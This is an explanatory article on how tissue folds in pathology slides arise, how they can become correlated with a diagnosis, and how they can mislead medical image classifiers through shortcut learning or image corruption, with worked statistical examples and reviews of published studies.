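# Tissue Folds and Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Classifiers

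## Tissue folds, digital slides and shortcut learning

A tissue fold is a crease in a slice of tissue on a microscope slide. The doubled tissue looks darker and thicker than its surroundings, and often blurred. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, mostly ignore folds. An image classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort pictures into categories, has no built-in rule for ignoring them. If folds appear more often on cancer slides than on benign ones, a classifier trained on those slides can score well by detecting folds, then fail at a laboratory where folds are unrelated to the diagnosis.

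Computer scientists call this shortcut learning. They have documented it in medical imaging for several kinds of unwanted mark, and there is direct evidence that folds disturb classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a case of a diagnostic classifier that used folds as its shortcut, though this is plausible and the mechanism is well understood.

### From specimen to slide

Laboratories receive tissue from a biopsy, which takes a small piece of a suspicious area, or from an operation that removes the whole lesion. Tissue soon starts to degenerate without a blood supply, so staff place it in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and preserves its structure. This step, called fixation, also hardens the tissue for cutting. A pathologist examines the specimen by eye and selects the parts to view under a microscope. Baths of alcohol and xylene remove the water from these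 parts, paraffin wax soaks in, and a technician casts each part in a wax block.

A microtome, a machine with a very sharp blade, then shaves slices off the block. The slices are typically 2 to 5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) thick, according to *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the pathology laboratory for computer scientists. Each slice floats on a bath of warm water until the technician lifts it onto a glass slide. The tissue is nearly transparent, so it needs a stain, usually hematoxylin and eosin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. A thin cover glass goes on top.

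Much of this is still done by hand, and every step can leave traces: burns from the surgeon's cautery, ink on the edge of the specimen, uneven stain, an air bubble under the cover glass. An artifact is anything in an image that comes from preparing, marking or recording it rather than from the patient's disease. Folds are the typical artifact of the cutting step. *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides* (Koparir, Tarakci Gencer and Sengur, 2026) describes how the slice can double over at the microtome, on its way to the water bath or as it goes onto the glass.

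Folds can come from the way a slice is cut and spread or from the tissue block itself. The troubleshooting section of *Protocol for tissue processing and paraffin embedding of mouse brains* lists a blunt blade, warm wax, a badly set blade angle and a water bath that is too cool as causes of wrinkled or compressed slices. The histology laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania recommends a bath of 38 to 42 °C, because a slice may not spread well in colder water and the wax melts in hotter water. Differences in tissue consistency can also produce folds during cutting, according to the University of Basel's *Additional Information* on its slide collection. Traces of water or solvent left in the block can cause folds too, and the University of Vigo's *Atlas of plant and animal histology* notes that the warm bath does not remove these. Skill helps, but even skilled histologists get folds, as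 Baker, Novikov and colleagues (2024) note in *Quality control for single-cell analysis of high-plex tissue profiles using CyLinter*.

### Why a fold looks dark and blurred

The darkness comes from the dye. Thicker tissue absorbs more of it, so a doubled slice looks darker and more strongly colored than the single layer beside it. Bautista and Yagi (2010), in *Improving the visualization and detection of tissue folds in whole slide images*, turned this into a simple calculation. Each pixel of a digital image has a red, a green and a blue value (R, G and B), here on a scale from 0 to 1. From these they computed luminance V, or brightness, and saturation S, or strength of color:

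V = (R + G + B) / 3

S = 1 − 3 · min(R, G, B) / (R + G + B)

A pale pink pixel with values 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85 has a luminance of 0.82 and a saturation of 0.14, so S − V is −0.68. A dark purple pixel with values 0.45, 0.15 and 0.45 has a luminance of 0.35 and a saturation of 0.57, so S − V is +0.22. In the images that Bautista and Yagi analyzed, S − V tended to be positive for fold pixels and negative for other tissue, despite differences in stain and scanner. Folds were mainly confused with cell nuclei, which also stain dark. This is a problem because pathologists look for signs of cancer in nuclei, among other structures.

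A fold can also blur the flat tissue around it. Before the detailed scan, many slide scanners take a quick low-resolution picture and use it to choose focus points, usually tens to hundreds of them, which set the lens's distance from the slide in each area. Folded tissue has a different focus depth from flat tissue, so if a focus point lands on a fold, the surrounding flat tissue comes out blurred, sometimes well past the crease. Bautista and Yagi considered this likely, since a fold's colors overlap with those of ordinary tissue and nothing makes the scanner avoid it. *Deep Features for Tissue-Fold Detection in Histopathology Images* (Babaie and Tizhoosh, 2019) gives the same explanation.

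Neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern image classifiers, can easily learn to recognize folds. Koparir and colleagues trained several on 2,127 images of folded and unfolded tissue from five organs. One standard network reached 98.7 percent accuracy in cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. Accuracy was only 67.7 percent when the network was trained on four of the organs and tested on the fifth, the small intestine, mainly because it flagged unfolded tissue as folded.

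### From slide to prediction

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of an entire glass slide. A high-magnification scan of a large sample can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and 10 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary classifier to process at once. Software therefore discards the areas of empty glass and divides the rest of the image into small squares called patches or tiles. At a common resolution of 0.25 micrometers per pixel, a patch 256 pixels wide covers 64 micrometers of tissue. A long fold crosses many patches, some of which may show little besides the fold.

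The classifier then needs training images labeled with the correct answers. In the most detailed form of labeling, a pathologist outlines the tumor, and every patch inside the outline is labeled "cancer." The network assigns each patch a probability of cancer, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error between that probability and the label. This repeats over many patches. Each label applies to the whole patch and does not show which pixels justify it.

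Outlining tumors is slow, but the pathology report usually already contains a diagnosis for the slide or the patient, so many projects train on one label per slide. A cancer slide can contain plenty of healthy tissue, so copying its label onto every patch could mislabel many of them, and Dammak and colleagues warn that the wrong labels would add a lot of noise. They recommend multiple instance learning, which treats the slide as a bag of patches with a single label and lets the model weigh the patches.

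In a common version, a network already trained on other images converts each patch i into a list of numbers, its features hᵢ. That network is often a pathology foundation model, a large network pre-trained on many slide images whose features developers reuse for specific tasks. A second, smaller network gives each patch a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the slide's summary is the weighted sum

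z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

A final layer turns z into a probability for the slide. Training adjusts the weighting and the final layer together, using only the slide's label to measure success. *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) points out that standard training does not explicitly identify which patches are the evidence. A heavily weighted patch may therefore show tumor or just something that accompanies tumor in the training slides.

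Jung and colleagues built a model with an added incentive to base its classification on a small part of the slide. In distinguishing two types of lung cancer, it needed on average about 8 of the roughly 6,000 patches per slide to reach 90 percent confidence in the correct type. In the example slides they show, the chosen patches lay on tumor, as they should. Ordinary models have no such incentive, so the figure does not describe them directly. It does suggest that even a small fold, crossing only eight patches, could in principle decide the result for a slide of thousands.

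### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and groups

Imagine a hospital whose cancer slides are often folded and whose benign slides mostly are not. It supplies 1,000 slides for training, with these invented numbers:

| | Folded | Not folded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 400 | 100 |
| Benign | 50 | 450 |

The rule "folded means cancer" is right for 850 of the 1,000 slides, without any examination of a cell.

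*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes between spurious correlations and shortcuts, terms that people often use interchangeably. A correlation is spurious, however strong, if it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The table above shows a spurious correlation, which anyone can find by counting slides before training starts. Determining whether a classifier trained on those slides has taken the shortcut requires separate evidence, because the classifier might have learned to recognize tumor cells and ignore the folds.

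Whether a fold is relevant also depends on the task. The quality-control networks of Koparir and colleagues are meant to detect folds, so using folds as a feature is not spurious.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test images resembling the training images but fail on images that differ systematically from them. They demonstrated this with a simple network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same layout very well, but it did no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training images, so the network could not have learned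 from them which rule its designers intended.

An older name for this behavior is the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary movements by its questioners.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy. To detect such shortcuts, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The hospital's slides fall into four groups: cancer with a fold, cancer without, benign with a fold and benign without. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. The fold rule has an average accuracy of 85 percent but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it misses every cancer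 without a fold and labels every benign slide with a fold as cancer.

Sagawa and colleagues measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in a real network, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds had water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network was 97.3 percent accurate on average and 60.0 percent accurate in its worst group.

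Average accuracy itself collapses if the correlation reverses, so that the artifact goes with the opposite label. Müller and Berens (2026) illustrate this problem with such a reversal between training and test data in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. If the two columns of the hospital's table were swapped, so that most benign slides were folded and most cancers were flat, the fold rule's accuracy would fall from 85 percent to 15 percent.

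### Corruption without a shortcut

Folds also cause errors that don't involve shortcuts. In a fold, cells lie on top of one another, the stain is too dark and the focus may be off, so a tumor can be hard to make out and healthy tissue can look abnormal. This corruption of the image can cause errors whatever correlations the training data contained. Training on more folded slides may reduce these errors, but it cannot restore detail that the image never captured.

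Baker and colleagues give an example from fluorescence imaging, where glowing antibodies mark particular proteins. In a sample of large intestine, the cells inside a fold appeared artificially bright for every protein measured. Software that grouped cells by their protein levels put those in the fold in a separate cluster, as if they were a distinct cell type. The software used no diagnoses, so it could not have learned a link between folds and disease.

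Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024) note in *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines* that pathologists usually ignore artifacts, and if one covers something important, the laboratory can often cut a new slice from the tissue block. An algorithm typically has to work with the image it receives.

Corruption and shortcut learning produce different patterns of error. Corruption affects slides with folds and can push the prediction in either direction. A fold shortcut also causes errors on slides without folds. In the hospital example, it misses 100 cancers even though the tissue is clearly visible. On folded cancer slides, the shortcut makes the classifier look better than it is.

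Kanwal and colleagues propose detecting folded patches and removing them before the diagnostic program runs. This is a sensible defense against folds that corrupt the image, but it could make a classifier that already depends on folds less accurate. Removing the patches would take away the one feature that led the classifier to the correct answer on folded cancers.

A single mistake is rarely enough to tell which failure caused it. Either one could lead a classifier to label a folded benign slide "cancer." The case for a shortcut is much stronger if the direction of the error depends on the training data, for example if the same network leans toward "benign" on folded slides when it is trained at a hospital where the benign slides are the folded ones.

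## How tissue folds come to be correlated with a diagnosis

Folds can predict cancer even if cancer doesn't cause them, because something else, such as the laboratory or the type of operation, may affect both how often tissue folds and what the diagnosis is. A correlation can also arise later, if people keep folded slides with one diagnosis and discard those with another.

Koparir and colleagues report folds in more than 40 percent of cases, which is common enough for a correlation with diagnosis to matter. But nobody appears to have published a count of folded and unfolded slides by diagnosis for a dataset used to train a diagnostic classifier, so the evidence for the four routes below is indirect. It is much better for some routes than for others.

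### Cramér's V

Cramér's V is a measure of association between two categories. It runs from 0, when they are independent, to 1, when they are fully tied. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, use it for the link between a slide's diagnosis and the hospital it came from. The same formula works for folds:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (N · min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

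Here O is the number of slides in one cell of a table, E is the number that cell would hold if the two categories were independent, N is the total number of slides, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns. Take another invented hospital, with a stronger correlation than the earlier one:

| | Folded | Not folded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 450 | 50 |
| Benign | 50 | 450 |

Half of the slides have folds and half show cancer, so each cell would hold 250 slides if the two were independent. Each cell's actual count differs from 250 by 200, which adds 200² / 250 = 160 to χ², for a total of 640. In a two-by-two table min(r − 1, c − 1) is 1, so V = √(640 / 1,000) = 0.8. The earlier hospital, with 400 folded cancer slides and 50 folded benign slides, has a V of 0.70. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) gives a V of 0.87 between bird and background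 for the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds.

V has no sign, so it stays at 0.8 if the two columns of the table trade places, even though folds then go with benign slides. A rule that predicts diagnosis from folds at one hospital may therefore fail at another with the same V. V is also rarely zero in a small dataset. With 100 slides and no real link between folds and diagnosis, chance alone typically produces a value a little under 0.1.

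### Laboratories that differ in cutting and in patients

A laboratory's blades, water baths and staff affect how often its tissue slices fold, while the patients of the hospital it serves determine how many of its slides show cancer. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a specialized cancer hospital, which might have more diseased patients in its data than a community hospital. If the cancer hospital's slides also have more folds, folds will correlate with cancer when a developer pools the two collections, even if they don't within either hospital.

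Suppose each hospital supplies 500 slides. At the cancer hospital, 80 percent of slides show cancer and 30 percent have folds. At the community hospital, 20 percent show cancer and 5 percent have folds. Within each hospital, folds are equally common on cancer and benign slides. In the pooled data, 125 of the 500 cancer slides have folds, compared with 50 of the 500 benign ones, which gives a V of 0.20.

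That is far below 0.8. Whenever the choice between two hospitals is the only thing connecting folds with diagnosis, the pooled V is the product of the V between hospital and diagnosis (0.60 here) and the V between hospital and folds (0.33). To reach 0.8 this way, both would have to be around 0.9. A classifier trained on such data would also have a better shortcut than folds, the center signature. This is the combination of traces from cutting, staining and scanning that reveals which laboratory made a slide. *The Impact of Digital Histopathology Batch Effect on Deep Learning Model Accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can easily pick up these traces.

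The best evidence that laboratories differ in tissue folding comes from Weng, Seper and colleagues' *GrandQC* (2024). They trained a program to outline folds, air bubbles, pen marks, blurred regions and other artifacts, using 420 slides on which analysts had marked these by hand. They then ran it on slides from 19 pathology departments and on all the diagnostic slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a widely used public collection of tumor slides.

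Within a single department, the share of tissue area covered by artifacts varied by up to 20 percent from slide to slide. The departments' averages also differed, both for all artifacts combined and for individual types. Weng and colleagues treat folds as a direct sign of the quality and speed of cutting. They chart the folded area for each department, but the percentages in their text are for all artifacts combined.

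The slides were not matched across departments, though. They came from earlier studies, public datasets and private collections, and did not all show the same organs. The cleanest set was a research collection of prostate tissue, which staff had prepared with unusual care. Some of the variation may therefore reflect what tissue the departments were cutting and why, rather than how well they normally cut.

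Folds can become correlated with diagnosis by this route only if the laboratories also differ in their share of cancer cases, and in several public datasets they barely do. Carretero and colleagues list slides by diagnosis and hospital for four tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer, with two hospitals per task. Before they deliberately changed the mix, V between hospital and diagnosis was between 0.03 and 0.07 in all four tasks. A difference in folding between the two hospitals, however large, could not by itself raise the V between folds and diagnosis above the hospital-diagnosis V for that task. For Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node images from several hospitals, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* gives a V of only 0.0004 between hospital and label.

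There is good evidence that laboratories differ in artifacts. These differences could plausibly make folds correlate with a diagnosis in datasets assembled from whichever hospitals are willing to share, but this is very unlikely in these benchmarks.

### Tissue type and specimen type

Some tissues are harder to cut flat than others. According to LabCE's *Microtomy Artifacts*, part of a training course for laboratory staff, any tissue can fold, but skin and layered tissues such as intestine are especially prone to it. MediaLab's *skin sectioning troubleshooting* lists competing layers of muscle, elastic tissue, fat and connective tissue as a cause of wrinkles.

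Fat causes problems at several steps of slide preparation. According to the medical reference StatPearls, specimens with a lot of fat are easily underprocessed, which makes them difficult to cut. Underprocessing may also leave behind the traces of water or solvent that cause folds. The University of Oxford's histology laboratory warns that fat-rich areas of breast and pancreas tend to lift off the glass. One contributor to Histonet, an email list for histology technicians, blames this kind of lifting for folds that appear only after staining. These accounts are based on practical experience, and none of the sources measured how often fatty tissue folds.

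The type of tissue can also vary with the diagnosis. A solid tumor may displace much of the fat in a breast, for example, so benign breast slides may contain more fat and have folds more often. Folds would then be correlated with the benign label, the opposite of the pattern in the invented hospitals. This is plausible, but no published fold counts support it.

The evidence for differences between organs is better. Weng and colleagues found that artifacts covered about 2 to 10 percent of slide area in TCGA, with substantial differences between organs, and they chart folds separately for each cancer type. A classifier that identifies a tumor's organ of origin could therefore encounter a correlation between folds and the label. These slides alone could not produce such a correlation for a classifier that separates cancer from benign tissue, because the collection consists of malignant tumors.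 Differences between collections make a correlation possible, but folds may not correlate with the label within any one diagnostic task.

Researchers could check some tasks with existing data. Patil, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Segmentation Based Quality Control of Histopathology Whole Slide Images*, ran a fold detector on more than 11,000 TCGA slides and released its predictions. Weng and colleagues released outlines of the artifacts their program found. Anyone could match these to the diagnoses for, say, two types of lung cancer and calculate V, which neither paper reports.

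Specimen size probably matters too. A needle biopsy yields thin strips of tissue, while an operation can yield pieces that nearly fill a slide and so have more room for a fold. Surgeons often remove an organ only after a biopsy has shown cancer. In a dataset that mixes the two kinds of specimen, large pieces, folds and cancer could therefore occur together, though this too is plausible rather than shown.

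*Peripheral compressing artifacts in brain tissue from stereotactic biopsy* offers a partial parallel, although the damage it describes came from the sampling and not from folds in a mounted slice. Surgeons took 477 samples from 80 cases with a side-cutting needle, and 57 of the samples had compressed or folded edges. The damage appeared in 19 of the 44 cases of glioma, a common type of brain tumor (43 percent), and in 11 of the 36 other cases (31 percent). The comparison group had about 16 cases, all of them gliomas. If those samples had clean edges, pooling the two groups would lower the share among gliomas to about 32 percent and nearly eliminate the difference. Mixing kinds of specimen can therefore hide a correlation as well as create one.

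Age might work in a similar way. Cancer becomes more common with age, and older tissue may be harder to cut cleanly. *Degradation of Proteoglycans and Collagen in Equine Meniscal Tissues* describes older specimens of horse meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, as particularly hard to cut without artifacts. However, cartilage is unusually tough, and the study doesn't show whether older human tissue folds more often.

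Anyone who counts folds with software should first check the software on each kind of tissue. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*, Browning, Jesus and colleagues (2024) tested PathProfiler, a quality-control program trained on prostate tissue, on 1,254 urinary and genital tract slides. It flagged 83 as poor, including 49 from large surgical specimens, but a pathologist found no significant problem with 39 of those 49. Counting the flagged slides alone would have linked large specimens to poor quality, mostly because of the program's mistakes. Weng and colleagues' program mistakes the dark pigment of some melanomas for air bubbles, which would correlate apparent air bubbles with a melanoma diagnosis.

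### Slides from different years or archives

A hospital may need fifteen years to collect enough slides of a rare cancer but find plenty of benign ones in last year's routine work. If the laboratory bought a better microtome or trained its staff differently in the meantime, the older slides will have more folds, and most of the older slides will show cancer. Folds can also become correlated with the diagnosis when the cancer slides come from a research archive and the benign slides from daily practice.

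Weng and colleagues tracked artifacts in about 13 years of slides from the University Hospital Cologne and found that slide quality changed from year to year. This makes the route plausible for folds, but it does not connect them to a diagnosis.

Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, tested whether a network could identify the year in which a laboratory had prepared a melanoma slide. The network chose between two years, spaced two years apart, so guessing would be right half the time. On slides from Kiel, it reached 82.0 percent for 2014 against 2016 and 83.5 percent for 2015 against 2017, but only 56.7 percent for 2016 against 2018. That pattern would fit a change in procedure around the start of 2016. Schmitt and colleagues don't identify one, but they suggest that abrupt changes, such as a new staining protocol, could explain why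 some years were much easier to tell apart than others. The experiment did not isolate folds from other traces of preparation.

Older archives can also be in worse condition. Haghighat, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, compared two sets of prostate slides from the same institution. Pathologists judged 9 percent of 107 slides from an archive covering 2001 to 2018 to be unusable, against 2 percent of 91 slides from 2019. Folding was among the defects, but poor focus and faded stain seem to have mattered more. Haghighat and colleagues attribute the difference to the slides' age. Age can fade a stain or loosen a cover glass, but folds normally form when the slide is made, so aging alone should not add many.

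Archives also differ in how staff handle the slides. Staff had wiped pathologists' ink off the prostate archive's slides before scanning, but ink remained on many TCGA slides. If a dataset took its cancers from one source and its benign slides from the other, ink would be a near-perfect clue to the diagnosis. Folds could become a similar clue if one archive recut its folded slides and another did not.

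Even public archives of similar material can differ in how much of the tissue is covered by artifacts. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) outlined artifacts by hand in regions 3 millimeters wide. Artifacts covered a median of 22.6 percent of a region in the TCGA slides they used for training and 14.5 percent in slides from another public archive. They grouped folds, ink, blur and other defects together, so the figures don't show whether folding differed.

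### Selecting and cleaning slides by diagnosis

A correlation can arise even if folds start out equally common in every diagnosis. Suppose a researcher has 500 slides of a rare cancer and 500 benign slides, and 20 percent of each have folds. The researcher keeps all 100 folded cancer slides because they are hard to replace, but discards 90 of the 100 folded benign slides. Folds now appear on 20 percent of the cancer slides but only 2.4 percent of the benign ones. V has risen from 0 to 0.27, and 100 of the 110 remaining folded slides show cancer.

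No published data show this happening with folds, but several of the necessary steps are ordinary practice. Babaie and Tizhoosh note that folded tissue can lead to slides being rejected in clinical work. Quality standards also vary with the specimen. In the PathProfiler trial of Browning and colleagues, the pathologist required the sharpest focus for prostate biopsies but needed to view some slides from large specimens only at low magnification. A defect that gets a biopsy slide rejected might therefore be acceptable on a slide from a large tumor.

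Pathologists can also ask the laboratory for more slices from the same block. *Deeper Sections* reports that pathologists at a hospital in Nepal did so in 125 of 464 cases, at their own discretion. If they ask more often when a case looks suspicious, those cases will have more slices to choose from. A researcher who picks the best slice per patient would then have fewer folds on the cancer slides. One who includes every slice would have more cancer slides, and more cancer patients with at least one fold. The direction of the correlation could therefore depend on how the researcher selects slices, which a paper might not mention.

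An automatic filter can remove more slides from one diagnosis than another even if it doesn't use the diagnosis. Parreño Centeno and colleagues worked with 270 slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph nodes with and without breast cancer. To compare several filters fairly, they kept only slides that could supply 4,000 patches under the strictest one, which limited both artifacts and empty background. This left 110 of 111 tumor slides but only 134 of 159 normal ones, so the share of tumor slides rose from 41 to 45 percent. Folds may have played no part, because a slide could fail for having too little tissue. But a filter aimed at folds could also have an uneven effect if folds differ between diagnoses.

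Cleaning does not have to create a correlation between folds and diagnosis. For the breast cancer database *Histological Hyperspectral Breast Cancer Recurrence Database (HistologyHSI-BC Recurrence)*, pathologists checked the selected regions of invasive cancer, early cancer and healthy tissue and found no folds in any of them. A classifier trained only on those regions can't learn to use folds as a shortcut, but its training also includes no examples of folded tissue.

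Selection by diagnosis may be the hardest of these causes to detect afterward. A dataset usually records which hospital a slide came from, and sometimes the year, but it does not include the slides that were discarded.

### Why a random split hides the correlation

Developers normally test a classifier on slides that they set aside before training. They usually choose these slides at random, which makes the test weak at detecting shortcuts.

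Suppose a developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 slides in the table with a V of 0.8 for testing. About 100 will show cancer, and about 90 of those will have folds. Of the roughly 100 benign slides, about 10 will have folds. V is again about 0.8, and the rule "folded means cancer" is right about 90 percent of the time on both the training and test slides. The developer sees a high score on images that were not used in training and has no reason to suspect a problem.

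A random split is meant to make the training and test sets alike, and it does so for folds as well as tumors. It is good at detecting overfitting, where a model learns random noise in its training data, because that noise doesn't recur in the test slides and the test score drops. Lin and colleagues stress that shortcut learning is a different problem, because the model has learned a real but misleading pattern. That pattern recurs in the test slides, so the score stays high.

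Common refinements to the evaluation do not remove the correlation between folds and cancer. Stratified splitting keeps the share of cancer slides equal in the training and test sets, but folds are still more common on the cancer slides in both. Keeping all of a patient's slides in one set stops the network from recognizing a patient, but folds are still more common among the patients with cancer. Cross-validation repeats the same test with different slides. Collecting ten times as many slides in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of a misleading score.

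A more informative test removes the correlation from the test set. Carretero and colleagues did this for hospitals. They built training sets of equal size in which V between hospital and diagnosis was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and kept V at 0 in the test set. If performance falls as the training V rises, the classifier has been relying on the hospital. The same design would work for folds if someone first recorded which slides have them.

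Testing at a new hospital is simpler, but whether it helps depends on where the correlation came from. If it came from differences between laboratories, it may well disappear at a new one. But if the type of specimen produced it, the new hospital probably also gets many of its benign slides from small biopsies and many of its cancer slides from large operations. A classifier that relies on folds could then score well at both hospitals and still misclassify a folded benign specimen as cancer.

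## What tissue folds do to image classifiers

Folds change what software measures on a slide and can make it detect cells that aren't there. It is less clear how often they change a diagnosis. One study measured how real folds affect predictions about cancer, and another tested a classifier on simulated folds. The rest of the evidence comes from tests that pooled folds with other artifacts or left them out.

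### Grading cancer with and without folds

Kothari, Phan and Wang (2013), in *Eliminating tissue-fold artifacts in histopathological whole-slide images*, tried to predict the grade of kidney and ovarian cancers from TCGA slides. Grade describes how abnormal a tumor looks under the microscope. Their software summarized each slide in 461 features, numbers that each describe a property of the image. It did not use neural networks, which did not yet dominate the field.

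Kothari and colleagues used a program that found folds by searching a low-resolution copy of each slide for connected areas with the color of folded tissue. They tuned and checked it on 105 slides with hand-marked folds. They then computed the features for the same slides with and without the folds. They found significant changes in 53 features for ovarian cancer and 30 for kidney cancer using a rank-sum test, which sorts the values from both versions together and checks whether one version tends to rank higher.

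Both versions came from the same patients and laboratories, so the changes must be due to the areas the program removed. The shifts were also fairly large. A rank-sum test treats the two versions as if they came from different slides, so a feature counts as changed only if it moves noticeably compared with the ordinary variation between slides.

Kothari and colleagues next built models to predict grade from the affected features. Removing the folds improved the predictions by 5 percent for ovarian cancer and 1 percent for kidney cancer. A model that used all 461 features might have improved less, since folds did not significantly change most of them.

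The simplest explanation for the gain from removing folds is that folds corrupt the image. A dark fold shifts a slide's average color and texture, which can hide the differences between grades, and removing the fold makes those differences visible again.

The gain is also evidence against a strong fold shortcut in these slides. If folds had been a reliable clue to grade in both the training and test slides, removing them should have made the predictions worse. A weaker fold shortcut is still possible, because folds could have been more common in high-grade training slides by chance. Removing the folds would then have reduced mistakes on the test slides.

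A different shortcut in the data could also produce a gain. Suppose many of the high-grade tumors came from one hospital with a distinctive stain. Folds add dark pixels that partly hide the stain, so removing the folds would make the hospital easier to recognize. The grade predictions would improve because the classifier was using the hospital to predict grade. This is plausible because MIBLab's *WSI Quality Control*, a summary of research by the same group, describes a separate experiment on four batches of kidney tumor images, in which the batch accounted for much of the variation in image features.

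Noise is a third possibility, especially for kidney cancer, where a gain of 1 percent amounts to one slide in a hundred. The fold detector also found only 47 percent of the folded area in ovarian slides and 55 percent in kidney slides, and it wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the unfolded tissue. That error rate matters because most tissue is unfolded. If folds cover 3 percent of an ovarian slide, the detector removes folds amounting to 1.4 percent of the tissue and unfolded tissue amounting to 1.9 percent, so more than half of what it removes is not folded.

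The ordinary tissue that the detector removes may not be a random sample, either. It may include many dark cell nuclei, whose appearance often helps determine a tumor's grade. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen tissue would be a useful comparison. Without it, corruption, a shortcut or noise could each explain the 5 and 1 percent gains.

A later experiment on TCGA's ovarian slides gives more reason for caution. In *How to learn with intentional mistakes* (2022), researchers in Frankfurt trained networks to distinguish cancerous from non-cancerous patches on 101 slides. Two experts rated each slide's quality, including its sharpness, staining and thickness. The networks did better on good slides, and quality varied with the hospital that supplied the tissue. Networks trained on slides from a high-quality site had a median accuracy of 96.2 percent on other slides from that site, but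 82.2 percent on slides from a lower-quality one.

The Frankfurt researchers then discarded every test patch that either of two automatic quality-control programs had rejected, but accuracy at the two sites did not change. Cleaning the training slides as well did not improve the networks and may have made them slightly worse. This was partly because the programs rejected usable patches. A pathologist would have removed only about three in five of one program's rejects and found most of the other's to be fine. The researchers did not test folds separately, and finding cancer is a different task from grading it. But their results show that quality, hospital and accuracy are hard to separate in the collection that Kothari and colleagues also used, and that cleaning the slides does not reliably help.

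### False tumor calls on benign tissue

In the GrandQC project, Weng and colleagues surveyed slide quality and tested existing diagnostic programs. Two of these programs, one for lung tissue and one for colorectal tissue, divide images into tumor and several other kinds of tissue. Artifacts caused the colorectal program to mark tumor in 7 of 33 benign regions (21 percent) and the lung program to do so in 18 of 105 (17 percent). When Weng and colleagues masked the artifacts first, neither program marked tumor in any of these regions.

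These counts cover all types of artifact, including blur, air bubbles and pen marks, so folds may have caused many of the errors or very few. The perfect result after masking is also less impressive than it sounds, because masking takes an area out of the analysis. This prevents the program from making a false call there, but also from finding a real tumor. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a pathologist may need to look again when artifacts cover a large area.

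Tissue image classifiers usually have to assign every piece of tissue to one of a fixed set of classes, with no option for "unknown," so they must give a fold one of those labels too. In a fold, two layers of nuclei overlap and look dark and crowded, as nuclei do in many tumors, which may be why classifiers label some folds as cancer.

Weng and colleagues show one error that a fold clearly caused. A third program, which detects single cells in colorectal cancer and sorts them into six types, detected cells that did not exist in a folded area and classified them as "epithelial/tumor" cells. This mistake could easily distort a count of tumor cells, but it is not quite a false diagnosis of cancer, because the class also includes the normal cells that line the bowel. A pathologist who reviewed the program's output on 200 slides traced misclassified cells to areas with artifacts, but Weng and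 colleagues give no figure for folds.

Folds could cause these errors just by corrupting the image, so the results don't show that the programs had learned to associate folds with cancer. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how often folds appeared on tumor and benign tissue in the training images.

### Simulated folds and blur

Simulating an artifact isolates its effect, because the same image can be tested with and without it. In *Stress testing pathology models with generated artifacts* (2021), researchers digitally added folds, bubbles, tears, marker lines, uneven lighting, uneven cutting and altered stain to images. They tested a published classification model and their own program for outlining structures in kidney tissue. Altered stain reduced performance the most, but folds, marker lines and uneven cutting also reduced it somewhat.

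They also found that the models' response could be nonlinear, so doubling the strength of an artifact does not necessarily double the damage. A classifier that handles a faint crease may therefore fail on a dark one, and testing at only one strength could miss this.

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest stress test of that period, on a network that detects prostate cancer. The researchers simulated twelve conditions, including blur, dust, stray threads, greasy fingerprints and different stains, but left out folds, which they considered too difficult to generate. They used six datasets, each with 50,000 tumor patches and 70,000 benign ones. The network had classified every patch correctly before the changes, so any error afterward was due to the simulated condition.

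Only the blur result is relevant to folds, and only indirectly. The mildest blur made the network miss 372 of 50,000 tumor patches. At the next level, which pathologists would still find tolerable, it missed 2,476, or 5 percent. The test included only patches that the network had classified correctly before blurring, so it could not detect any errors that blur might have corrected.

A fold can also blur the flat tissue around it, which could cause a network to miss a tumor outside the fold. Masking the fold would not prevent this unless the mask also covered the blurred area. How often blur causes such misses is unknown, because nobody in these studies measured how much blur real folds cause.

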